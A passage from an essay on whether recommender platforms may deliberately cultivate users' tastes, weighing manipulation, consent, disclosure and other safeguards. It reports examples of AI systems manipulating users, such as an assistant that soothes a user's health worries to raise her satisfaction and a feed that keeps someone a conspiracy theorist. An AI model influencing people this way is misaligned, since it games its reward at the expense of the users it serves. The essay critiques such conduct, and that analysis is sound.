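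"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives a system could pursue when preferences change, and finds that each either permits questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective requires every version of the person to consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping the gossip feed, the mixed feed fails this test, because the earlier Ines gives it a 5 and the gossip feed a 6. But if the designers pick better gossip for the mixed feed and raise her score for it to 6.5, both versions of Ines prefer it to the gossip feed. Such improvements won't always exist, but designers should look for them first, because then they don't have to favour one self over the other.

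### Later approval and frozen preferences

Whether Ines is glad in the end is a poor test of manipulation, because the recommender may have produced her gladness. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant produced it, just as the injection that made Sisyphus love rolling stones would also make him thank the gods for it.

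Later approval is therefore weak evidence. Suppose Ines thinks the tilt is equally likely to have helped her discover something she values or to have merely conditioned her. If 90 percent of people approve after a real discovery and 80 percent approve after conditioning, her approval raises the probability of a discovery only from 50 to 53 percent.

To make approval more informative, the platform could tell people exactly what it did, stop promoting the subject for three months, and then ask again. If 70 percent of the first group still approved but only 20 percent of the second, her approval would raise the probability that she belongs to the first group to 78 percent. These figures are invented, but a platform could measure how many people still approve after a pause.

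A person can have good reason to approve of an influence and still have been manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems right to do so if nothing else would work, but an honest way to help would have been better. If a designer secretly hides gossip from Ines because she once said she wanted less of it, the designer has less justification than the friend, since the designer could have asked her.

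Since later Ines can't settle the matter, a platform might decide to serve only earlier Ines and never change her. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can trap people. Suppose engineers train a therapy chatbot on what a user named Charlie wants at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If a system first measures Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy by those preferences is to keep him one. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

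Tomašev and colleagues model a related problem. In their simulations, an AI assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate:

Pull = strength of the assistant's influence × (estimated value − current value)

If Ines's interest in astronomy has grown to 0.5 but the assistant's estimate is still 0.2, and the strength of the assistant's pull is 0.3, it lowers her interest by 0.09. The slower it updates its estimate, the longer it holds her back. The paper concludes that assistants should adapt as people change. The model assumes this pull, so it isn't evidence that real assistants exert it, but a feed that keeps serving gossip to someone losing interest in it would fit the description.

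A ban on influence would also rule out changes that most people welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Serving the earlier self doesn't even guarantee that a person stays the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he became. Ines, too, might want to become an astronomer and then dislike it, so a platform that helps her has to let her change her mind.

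### No feed is neutral

Defenders of cultivation can reply that a platform cannot avoid influencing people's tastes, because it has to show some video first. A feed ranked by engagement encourages whatever people already click on, a feed of the newest posts favours whoever posts most often, and a random feed favours whatever is most plentiful. If every feed influences what people come to like, it seems better to choose the influence deliberately than to let it depend on advertising revenue.

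Cass Sunstein has made a similar argument for nudges, which steer people by slightly changing how they encounter a choice, without removing any options. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) quotes his claim that such influences are inevitable, so it is "pointless to wish them away".

People also form their tastes through other people's influence. Brown describes a proud son who wants to be a cancer doctor, and whose mother asks how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She is trying to influence his choice of career, and she is also helping him understand himself. If parents, teachers and friends may influence people in this way, it would be odd to forbid it only for software that many people use every day.

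But inevitable influence doesn't justify deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He also deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, which he could have avoided.

Koralus also questions how much influence is inevitable. Many old cities grew up without a planner, so urban planning isn't inevitable just because people live in cities. This comparison works less well for feeds, because engineers plan them, down to the weight of a single like.

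The argument from neutrality shows that designers are responsible for how a feed changes people, and that ranking by engagement isn't a neutral default. But it doesn't entitle designers to use whatever methods they like, even for a good purpose. Sunstein himself holds that officials who nudge people should be open about it and avoid manipulation.

### A new person doing the steering

Critics can accept all of this and still object that cultivation only replaces one manipulator with another. An advertiser used to decide what Ines should want, and now a well-meaning designer does. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that paternalistic manipulation imposes an end on someone, even if that end is the person's own happiness. The designer may also be harder to resist, because people are more wary of someone trying to sell them a telescope.

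Scale makes this worse. A teacher who overrates the cello affects a few hundred pupils, and other teachers will disagree, but one platform can promote the same taste to a billion people. Koralus warns that nudging by AI at this scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism", because people learn what is worthwhile by trying different things and comparing the results. If a platform moves everyone towards the same few pursuits, fewer people will discover anything the designers hadn't thought of.

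Koralus would rather have AI systems ask people Socratic questions than arrange their choices for them. A system could ask Ines what she hoped to find in astronomy and whether last week's videos had any of it. She would then do more of the judging herself. But questions can steer her too, since whoever writes them decides what she thinks about, so this approach only reduces the problem.

The critics are right that the unannounced tilt is manipulative. The charge is weaker for the announced course, because Ines can see who is steering her and refuse, provided that she really can refuse and the platform does only what it announced.

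### Safeguards

*Consent* in advance means that Ines agreed to the change before it happened. But an aspirant can't fully grasp the value she is working towards, so her agreement to "become an astronomer" would mean little. She would do better to agree to a month of the course and then decide whether to continue. Her agreement to take the course also doesn't cover every method of keeping her on it. The platform should need separate permission, for example, to shame her by showing her friends which lessons she had missed.

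Disclosure makes an influence visible, but not all manipulation is hidden. Klenk discusses a worker who wants a promotion and openly tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, with drinks until the rival relapses. A label reading "we are showing you this to keep you watching" would be just as honest, but it would help the user no more than the worker's openness helped his rival.

Researchers can test whether disclosure weakens an influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that reveals a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users, and measures changes in their beliefs to judge whether it protects them. A platform could run a similar test by telling only some users that its recommendations are tilted, then comparing how much tastes change in the two groups. If the notice made no difference, it would do more to protect the platform than its users.

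An *explanation* should disclose the influence and give the user a reason she can assess. Brown argues that people learn most about themselves from recommendations when they know why they received them. "Experienced observers suggest this for a first night with binoculars" gives Ines a reason she can assess, while "because you watched similar videos" hardly does. The explanation also has to be true. A platform could choose a video for its predicted watch time and then have a language model write an attractive reason for it, but it would then be deceiving Ines as well as being indifferent to her.

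An *easy exit* protects people best at the beginning. Bob would have left before his first conspiracy theory but not after his tenth, so a low rate of cancellations may show only that the influence worked. Platforms should therefore build in pauses that happen unless the person skips them. After each month of the course, for example, Ines's feed could stop promoting astronomy for a week and resume only if she chose to. If she leaves, the platform should also restore her old settings, though this won't undo the changes in her tastes.

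*Contestable goals* matter because a person can have many options and still have no say in the goal those options serve. Ji points out that ways of challenging automated decisions usually start from a fixed goal, such as getting a loan, and help the person reach it without helping them ask whether it is worth pursuing. On an astronomy course, Ines should be able to reject the platform's idea of success as well as a particular video. If the course aims at owning a telescope and she would rather learn the myths behind the constellations, she should be able to change the goal without starting again.

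*Separation from advertising* would remove one obvious motive for abuse. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A platform that cultivates tastes should bar its advertising staff from using similar knowledge about Ines. The company would still gain from keeping her on the app, so it shouldn't pay viewing-time bonuses to the people who set the aims of its courses.
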